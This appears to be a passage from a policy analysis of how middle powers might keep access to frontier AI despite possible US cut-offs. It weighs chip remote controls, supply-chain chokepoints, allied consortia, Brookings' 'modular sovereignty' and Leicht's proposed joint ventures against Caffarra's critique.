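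Remote controls inside the chips would change this. Members of Congress introduced a bill in 2025 that would require exported AI chips to be able to confirm their location, and Chinese officials questioned Nvidia that summer about possible back doors in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips could be switched off remotely. A buyer planning for a dispute with Washington would want to check this itself before relying on its installed chips.

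The United States could also threaten the consortium's owners, as it threatened SWIFT's. If the Commerce Department put the laboratory on a restricted list, every supplier with American business would have to choose between that business and the laboratory. So would the laboratory's industrial partners, which in the European laboratory's case include AMD. A stock of spare chips would not protect the laboratory against partners leaving.

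### Holding something the leader needs

A middle power may get more protection from being hard to replace than from owning part of a consortium. Winter-Levy and his co-authors, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, favour finding a chokepoint in the AI supply chain, meaning a product or service that the leading state cannot easily get elsewhere. They say the rest of a country's strategy should depend on how fast frontier models improve and on the frontier premium, which is the gap between the best models and the cheap or free ones.

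In the scenario they call "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. American companies have learned to stop competitors copying their models, export controls keep China short of chips, and security agencies want to limit who gets the strongest systems. A middle power could neither build a substitute nor download one. Its best hope would be that cutting it off would also damage the United States. The three researchers think such leverage is useful in almost every other future too, and they cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a bet that succeeded.

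Their argument fits the history of Intelsat, in which the prospect of European rockets and satellites changed American policy more than Europe's minority of votes did. This leverage also doesn't depend on the United States keeping a promise. Nobody has to state the threat, because American officials already know that their chips come from abroad.

It would work more slowly than an American cut-off, however. If ASML stopped selling to American companies and their suppliers, the machines already in factories would go on printing chips. Withholding ASML's engineers and spare parts, or TSMC's finished chips, would do harm much sooner. But ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in California, so the United States could retaliate by withholding those light sources. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence, which makes them unlikely to start such a dispute.

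Countries without a chokepoint would need another country to threaten retaliation on their behalf. A Dutch government might threaten to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines if the Netherlands lost access to frontier AI, but it would probably not take that risk for Portugal. A consortium could help if its members agreed in advance to treat a cut-off of one member as a cut-off of all. None of the proposals for AI consortia so far contains such a clause.

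A newsletter article by Forethought suggests that allied middle powers bargain with the United States, helping it win its competition with China in return for continued access to frontier AI and new military technology. Forethought acknowledges that it would be hard to make the United States keep its side of the bargain. The allies' help is worth most while the outcome is uncertain, so they would do better to insist on receiving model weights, chips and working data centres along the way than to accept a promise of access after an American victory.

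### Acting together

The Brookings paper prefers collective action and warns against using supply-chain positions to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It recommends "modular sovereignty", in which countries pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs and computing power, and keep control of how they use the results. They would still buy American technology but make sure no single supplier could stop their most important services.

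Brookings would concentrate on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways, ports and other places where it matters who controls the system. American companies are less established there than in chatbots. China is already strong in robotics, with 54 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, but many governments would not want a Chinese controller in a power station at any price. Europe, Japan and South Korea also have factories with plenty of data that could train such systems.

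Their governments could support the work mainly as customers. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, so committing 1 percent of that would bring in €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the EU's AI gigafactories. Brookings compares this to the launch orders that let Airbus invest before it had a market, and contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards while no one was responsible for a product. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also favours small groups whose members bring different strengths.

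Money and time are the main obstacles. Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than existing European funds can provide. Noetra expects its main robotics model around 2030. Collective action would therefore make more sense if progress is slow enough for late arrivals to catch up, or if good open models spare them the cost of building everything. If the best models pulled rapidly ahead, the coalition might not finish its system until after it was most needed.

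A consortium might also face American opposition before it had built anything. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains that Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined. Under the draft, according to Brookings, governments cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of allies. The letter had no date, and the State Department may never have sent it. As with SWIFT, a consortium's owners may have to weigh what they would lose elsewhere by taking part.

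### Joining the American laboratories

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, has proposed both a separate allied project and closer ties with American companies. In an interview with Reed, he estimated that building their own frontier models would cost allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American technology companies were expected to spend in 2026. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argued that middle powers could compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

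His later essay *Alliance Engine* proposes closer integration. American laboratories have the models but lack the industrial data and know-how of European manufacturers. Leicht wants governments to encourage joint ventures between them, with subsidies and looser rules on industrial data. American companies also need places to build data centres. Once a laboratory earned much of its income from products it could make only with German or Japanese partners, cutting those partners off would damage the laboratory too. The allies would get the best technology straight away instead of waiting years for an inferior substitute.

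The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), rejects this as dependence "moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". She asks who would control the combined system and keep the profits. Europe has already handed most of its cloud market to American companies, and she expects the same to happen in manufacturing unless Europe builds its own computing infrastructure. A factory that had trained its staff and organised its production around one company's model would find it expensive to leave, and the supplier could raise its prices.

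Caffarra also complains that the people promoting this idea disclose too little about who funds them. One funder, Astralis Foundation, is open about its role. Its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on the subject and lists Leicht as an adviser. Neither Caffarra's complaint nor Leicht's advisory role shows whether his argument is right.

The June 2026 order is a bigger problem for Leicht. A joint venture would give an American laboratory a reason to keep its partners, but the US government could overrule the laboratory, as it overruled Anthropic. Commercial pressure may still have some influence, since the government soon lifted that order after bargaining with the company. The pressure would be greater if a cut-off also stopped factories in Ohio that relied on German partners.

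Caffarra's alternative would still leave European data centres running mostly on American chips. It makes most sense when the frontier premium is small, because European companies then lose little by using open models on their own machines. Leicht's plan is more attractive when the premium is large and competitors with better models would drive those companies out of business. The terms of each joint venture would then matter a lot. A manufacturer that kept its own data, ran the model on its own premises and could switch to another within weeks would have much less to fear from a cutoff than one that could reach the model only through an American cloud account.
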